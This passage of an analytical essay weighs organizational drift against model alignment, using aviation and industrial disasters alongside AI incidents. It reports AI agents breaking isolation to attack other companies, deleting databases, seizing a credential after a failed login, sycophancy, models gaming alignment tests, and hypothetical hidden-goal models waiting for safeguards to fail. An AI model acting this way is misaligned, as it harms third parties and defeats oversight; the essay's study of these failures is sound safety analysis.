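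Other industries have long used safety cases, with mixed results. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

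An AI company could make the same mistake by copying the last model's safety case and changing the name and test scores. To prevent this, it could ask a separate team to find the weakest assumption in each new case and try to disprove it before training continues. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has studied.

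### No-fault incident reporting

No-fault reporting addresses structural secrecy by letting people report bad news without punishment. Barkett and colleagues recommend a version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States report mistakes. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally does not penalize someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

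Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, made a similar case after the Hugging Face breach. Buie-Moltz quotes him warning that companies might hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically led to punishment or shutdowns. Concern about reputation can also discourage disclosure. According to thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, when OpenAI described problems with an internal model that it had taken offline to build new safeguards, it kept the news off its official account because it worried about seeming to promote itself.

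Protecting individual staff avoids much of the risk that leniency could let a careless company escape responsibility by confessing. An engineer who reported the message board in May would be safe from punishment, but the company would still be liable for ignoring the report. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares this to product recalls, where companies need both reasons to disclose defects and credible penalties if they fail to act.

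Even when people trust a reporting system, they can't report behavior they never detect, and they rarely report what they consider normal, as at Alaska Airlines. The system can also decay if reports go unread or, like the forum complaint about Microsoft's chatbot, never get past the support desk. The share of reports that lead to a change would be a better measure of how well the system works than the number of reports.

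### Outside audits and investigations

Independent audits are a remedy for the normalization of deviance because an outside auditor can question a standard that insiders have come to accept. They also counter structural secrecy if the auditors can publish what they find. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress, includes independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when audits lose their independence. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Cooperation between Boeing and the FAA, mostly successful for decades, had replaced independent checks. Barkett and colleagues recount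 that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis, and that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

AI auditors face a similar danger because they often need a company's permission for access, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face breach. Barkett and colleagues argue that evaluators should have access without needing the developer's cooperation, and should be funded by someone other than the developer. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. The board can only recommend changes, so it works best alongside a regulator with the power to order them.

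Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them well. The cases show how weak oversight fails, but measuring how many accidents stronger oversight prevents would require a comparison with similar organizations that had it.

### Published frameworks and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes a company's marginal boundary public. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

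*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, because rules written too early could lock in poor methods. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

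Experience with pollution suggests that disclosure works better when someone checks it. After the Bhopal disaster, the United States required factories to report their toxic releases, and the reported amounts fell substantially. But Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the accuracy of self-reported data*, found that large reported drops in lead and nitric acid emissions did not match air measurements. An AI company's account of its own tests could be just as unreliable, even if no one lies.

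SB 53 also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. The developer can write the next version so vaguely that violating it becomes almost impossible. Publication helps only if someone with the standing to object compares the new version with the first one as well as the previous one.

Ziosi and the other writers consider the law a first step. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Independent evaluators may be hard to find because much of the expertise is inside the companies. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

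## What the cases share, and how strong the drift explanation is

The records of the Alaska Airlines crash show a gradual change in how often mechanics greased a screw, and the accident that followed. None of the AI cases offers clear evidence of both a gradual change and a resulting accident. Rules or practice changed step by step in some cases, as with OpenAI's testing time, but nobody has traced an accident to those changes. In the cases where something went badly wrong, it is less clear that the organization's standards had slipped beforehand.

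### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of pressure | Standard that existed | Warning available | Who could act | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2022–23 | Probably competition with Google | Joint safety review with OpenAI | A user's complaint from India; OpenAI's reported advice to wait | Bing's managers | Hostile replies, then a cap on conversations | Deliberate gamble on a public test |
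| OpenAI's testing time, 2024–25 | Launch dates and rivals' releases | Tests required, but no minimum time | Testers' complaints | OpenAI's leaders | No known accident | Faster, automated testing |
| Anthropic's framework, 2024–26 | Fear of falling behind less careful rivals | Its own published policy | Its models were getting harder to clear | Anthropic's leaders | Weaker promises, though existing safeguards stayed | Learning what can be measured |
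| Sycophantic ChatGPT, 2025 | Good user ratings | No release test for sycophancy | Expert testers' unease | Staff who approved the release | OpenAI withdrew the update within days | Missing standard |
| ChatGPT and self-harm, 2024–25 | A push to raise use, according to the Raine family | Ban on enabling self-harm | Weaker results in long conversations, though it is unclear when OpenAI knew | OpenAI | Lawsuits; OpenAI denies causing a death | A safeguard that never worked well in long conversations |
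| Coding agents, 2025–26 | Users' time and effort | Approval prompts and verbal instructions | Researchers' warnings and earlier faults | Users, toolmakers and hosting companies | Deleted databases, later recovered | Informed choices and missing barriers |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Little evidence | Isolation from the internet and other agents | Signs in May, June and July | On-call staff and incident leaders | Break-in at another company | Misaligned models and poor management |

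Rasmussen's migration model best fits the case of OpenAI's testing time. The pressure was in one direction, and testers who compared their deadlines with earlier ones said they had less time. The model fits the sycophantic update less well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that it could have relaxed, so that case looks mostly like a missing standard.

Vaughan's normalization of deviance best fits Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company raised as its models approached it. Ordinary learning better explains other revisions, such as dropping a sixfold buffer that nobody could measure. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy is the best available explanation for why OpenAI's staff did not connect the warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

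Snook's practical drift fits the coding agents best, because users replaced prompts designed for the worst case with rules that suited their daily work. The theory also partly fits Microsoft's unreviewed test in India and ChatGPT's failures in long conversations. In both cases a written rule stayed in force while practice departed from it, but nobody has shown that practice ever followed the rule more closely.

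Bing Chat's public launch and a programmer's decision to turn off every permission prompt look more like deliberate gambles than drift. In the Replit case, a barrier was missing because the database was shared.

The Hugging Face breach comes closest to having both a gradual change and an accident. OpenAI's staff saw agents break the isolation rule, work continued, and a break-in followed. But these events took about six weeks, and nothing published shows that the staff became more tolerant of violations during that time.

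### Four mechanisms in AI development

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are prone to drift toward failure however capable their models become. They drew four mechanisms from *Challenger*, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had grown used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds. When a relief valve stuck open there, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the operators misjudged the state of the reactor.

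The paper finds all four mechanisms in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** A few companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. Safety work looks like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from past success.** Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Each release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model.
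- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a warning may not reach the people who decide.
- **Weakening outside oversight.** Companies write, run and enforce their own tests. Outsiders fall further behind because people gain the necessary expertise by building the models.

Each of the three historical disasters mainly illustrates one or two of these mechanisms. Barkett and colleagues consider AI companies more exposed because all four mechanisms operate in them at once, and most of the companies are no more than about ten years old.

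The evidence for the four is uneven. Structural secrecy has good support from the Hugging Face warnings and the complaint about Bing Chat. The evidence for production pressure is strong on testing time but not on OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations in July 2026. False assurance is harder to document because it concerns what people inferred from success. The clearest example is Willison's admission that he felt safer each time his coding agents did no harm.

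"Weakening" describes the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing, but not outside oversight of AI. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic, so there was no established oversight to erode, and in some places oversight has grown, as with California's SB 53. The danger they describe may still be real, but it comes from a lack of oversight.

They concede that they cannot prove a drift is under way, because its full record exists only after the failure. They acknowledge that one would also expect companies learning under difficult conditions to lose safety researchers and revise their safety frameworks, and that the timing of the revisions only partly tests which explanation is right. The theory came from physical engineering, where an inspector can measure a burned seal. The important properties of an AI model are harder to measure. This makes deterioration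 harder to prove, though they think it also makes the problem worse. They also concede that they treat companies and governments as though the same forces acted on both.

One proposed study would compare the accounts of people who left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. If several of them independently described the same decline in safety, the evidence for normalization would be stronger. However, people who resign over safety are more likely than their colleagues to think it has declined, so the study would also need interviews with staff who stayed.

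### Hindsight

After an accident, earlier decisions look like steps toward it. At the time, each was one of many changes, most of which did no harm. A critic can therefore argue that investigators find drift because they already know which changes led to an accident.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers this objection for accident analysis in general. He argues that hindsight distorts judgments of blame, because what looks obvious afterward may not have been obvious to a reasonable person beforehand. But he argues that hindsight helps with prevention, because it reveals things the participants could not see. Investigators look for "but-for" causes, conditions without which the accident would not have happened. Such a condition can be a real cause even if nobody could have predicted the accident from it.

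This is a good defense of asking what would have stopped the Hugging Face breach. It gives weaker support to California's claim that the breach was "entirely foreseeable," which is a judgment of blame. It also doesn't establish drift. Leaving one monitor off can be a but-for cause without any trend. Showing drift requires records from several dates that show safety getting worse. The lubrication schedules at Alaska Airlines met that requirement because the airline set each interval before the crash.

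### Studying only the organizations that failed

Looking only at disasters can make common conditions seem dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 companies had a major accident, and that all 10 were under production pressure. If 80 of the other 90 were under pressure too, the accident rate among companies under pressure was about 11 percent, only slightly higher than the 10 percent rate among all companies.

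The research on normalization is vulnerable to this criticism. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that 21 of their 33 studies used secondary data, such as accident reports, and another seven were case studies. They describe the literature as mostly conceptual and their own model as untested. The consistent pattern that Barkett's paper reports from this review therefore largely reflects how researchers describe normalization. The pattern was also uneven, with acceptance of risk as normal appearing in 8 of 9 papers on process industries but only 3 of 14 on healthcare.

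Better evidence comes from a study of the pharmaceutical industry that did not select companies for having failed. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) uses years of inspection data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to study how closely factories followed their quality routines. The tendency to decay was widespread, but inspections halted it. Factories also differed considerably. Mergers appeared to cause decay, and acquisitions to stop it.

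*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* examined every company that introduced an FDA-approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. A serious error led a company to focus more on safety and less on goals such as efficiency and innovation. This effect weakened over time, the company returned to its other goals, and further errors followed.

These two studies answer much of the objection. They show that decline is common even among companies that were not chosen because they had a disaster, and that it is often reversible. This supports Rasmussen's picture of a fading counter-gradient more than it supports a one-way slide. But a lapse in a drug factory's routine is not a catastrophe, and nobody has published similar data on AI companies' safeguards.

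### Whether drift can explain any outcome

The drift explanation can be made to fit any result, so it does not explain why one occurred rather than another. If a company loosens a rule, a believer in drift can call it migration. If the company tightens the rule, the believer can call it a counter-gradient, and if no accident follows, they can say the company has not reached the boundary yet. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls the idea a "mystifying construct" that neglects engineering design and people's economic reasons for improving how they work. The economic criticism does not apply well to Rasmussen, whose model starts from the pressure to cut costs, but the complaint about vagueness is fair.

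The reply is to make a narrower claim than "AI companies drift", which is too vague to test. One such claim is that OpenAI's staff will take longer to stop a run after a severe alert the longer ago the Hugging Face breach was. The pharmaceutical study of learning and forgetting suggests that this will happen unless another serious error renews the company's attention. The prediction would be wrong if response times stayed short for several years without such an error.

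*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar commitment by adopting the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that good design can prevent it or "leading indicators" can detect it during operation. An indicator must be able to show that nothing is wrong, so a company that chose its indicators in advance and found them steady would have evidence against drift, provided they measured the safeguards that mattered.

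Recording practice and limits separately also helps. Krasnovsky's *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* used recorded histories of software to distinguish changes in how a system ran from changes in the limits set for it. An AI company could similarly check each new model and its safeguards against both the first and current versions of its safety framework. If they passed only the current version, that would show that the limit had moved, and the company would have to explain why.

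### Drift without an agreed limit

Industries such as nuclear power have public limits on risk, but AI does not. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, had raised this problem the year before in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written with Myers West. The paper defines a risk threshold as the level below which society may accept a risk and above which someone must act. In the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts have largely set such thresholds together. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and "AI safety" organizations have taken over this decision for AI, citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards.

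Their main example is the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. His design target was lower, at 1 per 100 million. For the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, the upper limit would allow 50,000 deaths a year and the design target would allow 5.

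Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military AI, but the gap they describe affects other uses too. Even under California's SB 53, developers choose most of their own limits. Without a public threshold, outsiders can show that Anthropic loosened a rule, but they can't show whether the old rule was stricter than society needed or the new one is too lax.

Drift is possible even without an agreed standard. Rasmussen's boundary depends on what can cause an irreversible accident, whether or not anyone has agreed on it. Vaughan's theory requires an earlier standard, but it can be the company's own. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face violated OpenAI's own isolation rules, which didn't need government approval. But the objection holds where a company had no rule, as with the sycophancy test.

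Changing expectations are another source of confusion. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) points out that no industry has a universal standard of acceptable risk, and finds that the meaning of "safety" has widened for AI. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with death, injury and damage to property or the environment, but people now also use the word for milder harm to mental wellbeing and for systemic injustice. A chatbot that flatters its users might once have counted as a poor product and now counts as unsafe. Critics could then mistake higher expectations for lower performance, so an investigator has to judge the old and new products by the same definition of safety.

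### Companies that discuss their own risks

AI companies publish safety research, warn about catastrophic risks and employ people to look for problems. Barkett and colleagues concede that the field is much more aware of its dangers than NASA, Boeing or the US nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not prevent normalization if the structures that cause normalization stay in place, but admit that this is hard to verify.

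NASA's reviews of the O-rings and OpenAI's discussions of sycophancy before April 2025 give them some support. In both organizations, people knew about a hazard but had no reliable way to act on it.

Openness still makes a difference. Outsiders could see from Anthropic's published revisions that a threshold had moved, and its disclosure of late tests gave critics evidence they could not have found themselves. But safety is also part of some companies' public image, so how much they publish about risk is a poor measure of how much they accept.

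Awareness of a danger can also count against drift as an explanation. The managers Vaughan studied sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. If a company's leaders have warned that a certain kind of model could be catastrophic, and then release one without the protection they called necessary, they cannot easily claim that the danger had come to seem normal. They are more likely to have gambled deliberately, perhaps because they thought a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

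### Organizations that run hazardous systems safely

Some organizations seem to resist drift for decades. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers at a time when most research concluded that organizations doing such work would eventually fail spectacularly. Later work on high-reliability organizations also covered air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. The researchers attributed good safety records to leaders who prioritized both safety and performance, a shared culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and backup systems.

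*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) questions how far these lessons apply. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can easily postpone flights in bad weather, and safe landings are its main goal. In wartime, other goals compete with safety. The technology also changed slowly, and the people who ran it knew almost everything technical about it.

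NASA's space shuttle program, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers for over 4,000 critical components, according to Dulac and colleagues. Each waiver allowed the shuttle to fly with a possible problem unresolved. An AI company resembles the shuttle program more than a peacetime carrier because its technology changes every few months, nobody fully understands its models, and it can lose customers if it delays.

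The definition of high reliability is also a problem. Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier researchers, proposed counting how often an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would qualify. If each weekly user of ChatGPT counted as one opportunity for disaster, OpenAI would have passed nearly 50,000 of them every minute in early 2025. Accident rates for the same activity over the same period would be a fairer measure.

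These studies also chose organizations for their good records, the opposite of the selection bias in disaster research. *Organizing for Reliability* reports that the original research began with three subunits rather than whole organizations. A flight deck can work reliably within a navy that makes poor decisions, and a reliable security team would not show that an AI company makes careful decisions about releases.

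High-reliability research nevertheless gives a good reason to reject the claim that drift is inevitable. Its cases suggest that safety lasts longest where work can be delayed and where one failure does not immediately cause another. AI companies could copy some of this by leaving spare time in release schedules, so that testers could investigate strange results, and by separating agents more strongly, so that a weakness found by one agent would not become available to hundreds.

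### What would count against drift in a given company

Investigators could distinguish drift from its main rivals with records that an AI company should be able to produce.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A safeguard performs as well on the same realistic test after several years of strong competition | That safeguard did not drift |
| The safeguard was just as weak when the company introduced it | A gap in the original design |
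| Managers' messages from before the decision describe the harm as likely and accept it | A deliberate gamble |
| The company loosens a rule because of new evidence, and serious faults do not increase | Learning |
| Safeguards weaken just as fast in teams without deadlines, budget cuts or rivals | A cause other than production pressure |
| The model behaves worse although staff, rules and safeguards have stayed the same | A change in the model |

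Several of these could be true at once. A company might drift in how it reads alerts while learning to write better tests, so each safeguard should be tracked separately. A steady result also means little if the test cannot detect the relevant failure, as with OpenAI's single-question tests on self-harm.

Small tests could miss a real decline. Suppose a company stages 50 violations a year, and its responders stop the run in 45 cases one year and 44 the next. The results look steady, but the 95 percent confidence interval would include a fall of about 14 percentage points in the true rate. With 500 violations a year and the same percentages, the interval would include a fall of at most about 6 points. The company would have to choose the tests before it saw the results and keep them similar from year to year, or a change in difficulty could hide the decline.

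## Does organizational drift weaken the case for putting model alignment first?

If a company can become less safe while its models behave well, perhaps it should spend less effort on the models and more on its own organization. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious accidents come mainly from organizations migrating toward the boundary of safe performance.
2. Organizations migrate however well their models behave.
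3. Alignment work does not slow this migration. It may even speed it up, because people use a well-behaved model more widely and check it less.
4. Alignment therefore deserves less priority than it gets now.

### Who holds the premises

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) supports the first premise. Safeguards tend to weaken as people adapt their work to save time and money, and Leveson argues that most accidents in complex systems of people and technology happen this way. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies the same approach to AI.

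Barkett and colleagues hold the second premise. They complain that research has concentrated on dangerous or misaligned models and neglected the organizations that build them. But they also call interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, a prerequisite for safety, and they want more funding for it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to the conclusion. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so work on the model alone is unlikely to achieve much, though they don't consider aligning models useless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect people and organizations to stay in control of advanced AI, and recommend making society resilient as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

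The third premise extends Rasmussen's observation that people use up added safety margins, and has the least evidence behind it.

Researchers on the other side consider misaligned models the main danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if anyone builds AI far more capable than people with anything like current methods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

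### Whether old accidents are a guide to new ones

Leveson's main illustration of migration is the Bhopal disaster. Managers at the chemical plant had switched off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, until almost any slip could cause a major accident. A similar leak the year before had done much less harm. A single disaster can show how migration works but not how many accidents it causes, and the other disaster studies and the AI cases don't establish that number either.

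Even if migration caused most accidents in older industries, the hazardous parts of those industries were passive. Leveson points out that whether a valve is safe depends on the plant around it. This is also true of an AI model, up to a point. But an AI agent may try other routes when something blocks it, which a valve does not do. After a login failed, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a working key on its own. A theory based on passive components could therefore underestimate how much the model itself matters.

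### Harm without misbehavior

The second premise is easier to defend, because a safeguard can fail even when no model misbehaves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. This failure was not drift either, since the gap apparently existed from the day the filters came into use.

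For those eleven months, the model still had its own training to refuse if a contractor asked for help with a weapon. An aligned model is a safeguard that stays in place when someone forgets, removes or misconfigures the others.

That protection is limited when the user hides the purpose of a request. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should click a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Better defenses, such as email scanners, are outside the model.

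Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. An agent that breaks into another company's systems usually has much more information than a model asked to write one email, because it can see the commands it runs and often the instructions it is breaking. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, so missing context doesn't explain why they joined in.

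Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which every component worked as specified. A computer controlled the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were after any fault. One day, the computer had added the catalyst and only begun to increase the cooling water when a gearbox signaled low oil. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

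The accident supports the case for looking at the whole system, because more reliable parts would not have prevented it. But the computer followed its specification rather than the engineers' intention, which was surely to keep the reactor cool. A model that understood and pursued that intention might have raised the water flow, if it had permission to act and knew the catalyst had been added. Alignment means more than obeying a specification, so it could prevent some accidents that look purely organizational.

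### How a capable model enlarges a small lapse

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three escapes Anthropic had already reported. In each, a testing partner had misconfigured the network so that Claude models could reach real organizations' systems, and the models then entered them. The new case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the first search had missed the set of records containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

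Anthropic and its critics have disagreed about the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress to blame the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals", then walked the letter back. Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

OpenAI's critics make the opposite complaint, that the company blames its models to protect its managers. Either explanation can be convenient for a company, because blaming a setting protects its product's reputation and blaming a model makes its own decisions look less important.

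Comparing runs under the same conditions is more informative than asking which explanation suits a company. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, which was then standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organizations. It had the same access in the other 34 runs but took no such action, so the access alone was not enough to cause harm. AISI's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. The newer models also said more often that the scenario was a test, so some of the improvement may come from that suspicion rather than better alignment.

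The less often a model misbehaves, the longer staff have to catch a lapse before it does harm. If a model causes harm in 9 of every 43 runs, mistakenly connecting it to the internet will do damage after about five runs on average. If it causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, the average is 10,000 runs.

But a model's good behavior can also hide the decay of the other safeguards, as defense in depth does, so the longer period is useful only if someone spends part of it testing those safeguards.

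### A worked example

A simple formula shows how alignment and drift interact:

Expected incidents = number of tasks × rate of harmful attempts × share of attempts that safeguards miss

The figures in the table are invented. In both rows, the model makes one harmful attempt in 100,000 tasks.

| | Tasks | Share missed | Expected incidents | Incidents after a tenfold alignment gain | Incidents avoided |
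|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After drift | 10,000,000 | 50% | 50 | 5 | 45 |

In the second row, people use the model ten times as much and the safeguards miss five times as large a share. Expected incidents rise from 1 to 50 even though the model has not changed, as the second premise predicts. But the same alignment gain now avoids 45 incidents instead of 0.9. Drift has made alignment 50 times as valuable, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

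The formula supports work on safeguards just as strongly. Restoring them to a 10 percent miss rate after drift would reduce expected incidents from 50 to 10, and making the alignment gain as well would leave 1. If the company had already made the alignment gain, repairing the safeguards would avoid only 4 incidents instead of 40, so each kind of work prevents more incidents when the other has gone badly.

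Which should come first therefore depends on what each costs. If the tenfold alignment gain cost twice as much as the repair, the repair would avoid 40 incidents for half the money and should come first. No company has published the figures needed for this comparison on a real model.

A model that attempts harm once in 100,000 tasks would seem well behaved to almost everyone who used it. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether such models could still be very dangerous. RohanS is about 90 percent confident that today's AIs do a reasonable job of what people intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, RohanS thinks this is about 80 percent likely to stay true up to early superintelligence, and believes that rare misbehavior could still create more than a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks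 most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have bad large-scale goals, but that rare bad goals in other AIs make this outcome more likely.

If Cotton-Barratt is right, a steady rate of attempts is a poor description of the main danger. An AI with a consistent hidden goal might make no harmful attempt in millions of tasks and then act when it expected the safeguards to fail, so the past rate of attempts would be little help in predicting the next one.

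### When the gain causes the drift

The table assumes that use grows and safeguards weaken for reasons unrelated to the alignment gain. The third premise contradicts this. If the gain led people to use the model ten times as much and let safeguards weaken to a 50 percent miss rate, the right comparison would be between 1 incident without the gain and 5 with it, so better alignment would have made the total harm five times as large.

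People would also complete ten times as many tasks, so the risk per task would halve, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 2,000,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. A society may accept more minor data losses in return for much more useful work, but not a higher total chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

A tenfold gain would backfire in this way only if use and the miss rate grew by factors whose product was more than ten. If both doubled, expected incidents would still fall, from 1 to 0.4. The usage data on coding agents show that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they don't show that better alignment is the cause. A company could test this by giving similar teams the same model, telling only some of them about its good alignment results, and comparing how carefully the teams checked its work.

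### When failures are connected

The formula also assumes that safeguards are equally likely to catch any harmful attempt. Before drift, the model makes 10 attempts and the safeguards catch 9. Training might remove those 9 and leave the one that the safeguards miss. The model would look ten times better aligned, but expected incidents would not fall.

This could happen if a company trained its models against the behavior its monitors already detect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. METR (2026), in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough and noted misaligned behavior that the tests had missed.

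Alignment can also be more valuable when failures are connected. Many safeguards are now AI models that monitor other models' actions, and they may share those models' faults. If a tenfold alignment gain also made the monitors more reliable, so that they missed 25 percent after drift instead of 50 percent, expected incidents would fall to 2.5 instead of 5.

The rate of harmful attempts also depends on the organization. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the research model that learned forbidden workarounds both came out of OpenAI's training. If a rushed training schedule doubled the rate of attempts, the 50 incidents after drift would become 100. The company's mistakes can therefore weaken alignment too, since the same people train and test the model under the same deadlines. Some organizational reforms, such as giving testers more time, are also alignment work.

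### Why METR thought the present risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low for three reasons. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. They are also unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways Anthropic has not noticed, especially in ways that affect their behavior in every context. Finally, safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The Next Web notes that Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of this risk from very low in February to low.

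Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

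The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions. Even so, the judgment about capabilities is three researchers' best guess.

If they are right, neither side of the priority debate can take much credit for the absence of a catastrophe so far. No one has shown that alignment training or monitoring could contain a much more capable model. Limited capability is also the only protection that companies are working hard to remove. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

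Capability can enter the formula as the share of missed attempts that end in catastrophe. Suppose that share is now 1 in 1,000, because models seldom have the skill to carry out a dangerous plan, and that it rises to 1 in 10 for later models. The risk then grows a hundredfold. Tenfold improvements in both alignment and safeguards would only bring it back to its present level. A company that kept alignment and safeguards as good as they are today would lose most of its safety margin without relaxing either.

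This is a reason to work on alignment before it seems urgent, and an equally good reason to repair monitoring now, while an attempt that monitoring misses is still likely to be a near miss. Barkett and colleagues add that people might not be able to learn from an AI disaster as NASA and the aviation industry learned from theirs, because it could be too severe to recover from or too hard to understand.

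### Insufficient, less urgent or the wrong target

The conclusion that alignment deserves less priority could mean that alignment is not enough on its own, that other work is more urgent at the margin, or that alignment is the wrong target.

Drift is good evidence that alignment is not enough, and many people who work on alignment agree. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, focuses on the technical side of the problem but calls the other aspects "crucially important" too. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

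Whether alignment is less urgent at the margin depends on who is deciding. A small software company that uses a coding agent cannot retrain the model but can keep its backups where the agent cannot reach them, so its next hour is almost always better spent on safeguards. A developer can work on both alignment and safeguards, and may find that some of the easiest gains come from using measures it already has. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, for instance, its customer instructions and software cut models' attempts to compromise systems more than a hundredfold, yet it had left them out of the runs that led to the Hugging Face breach.

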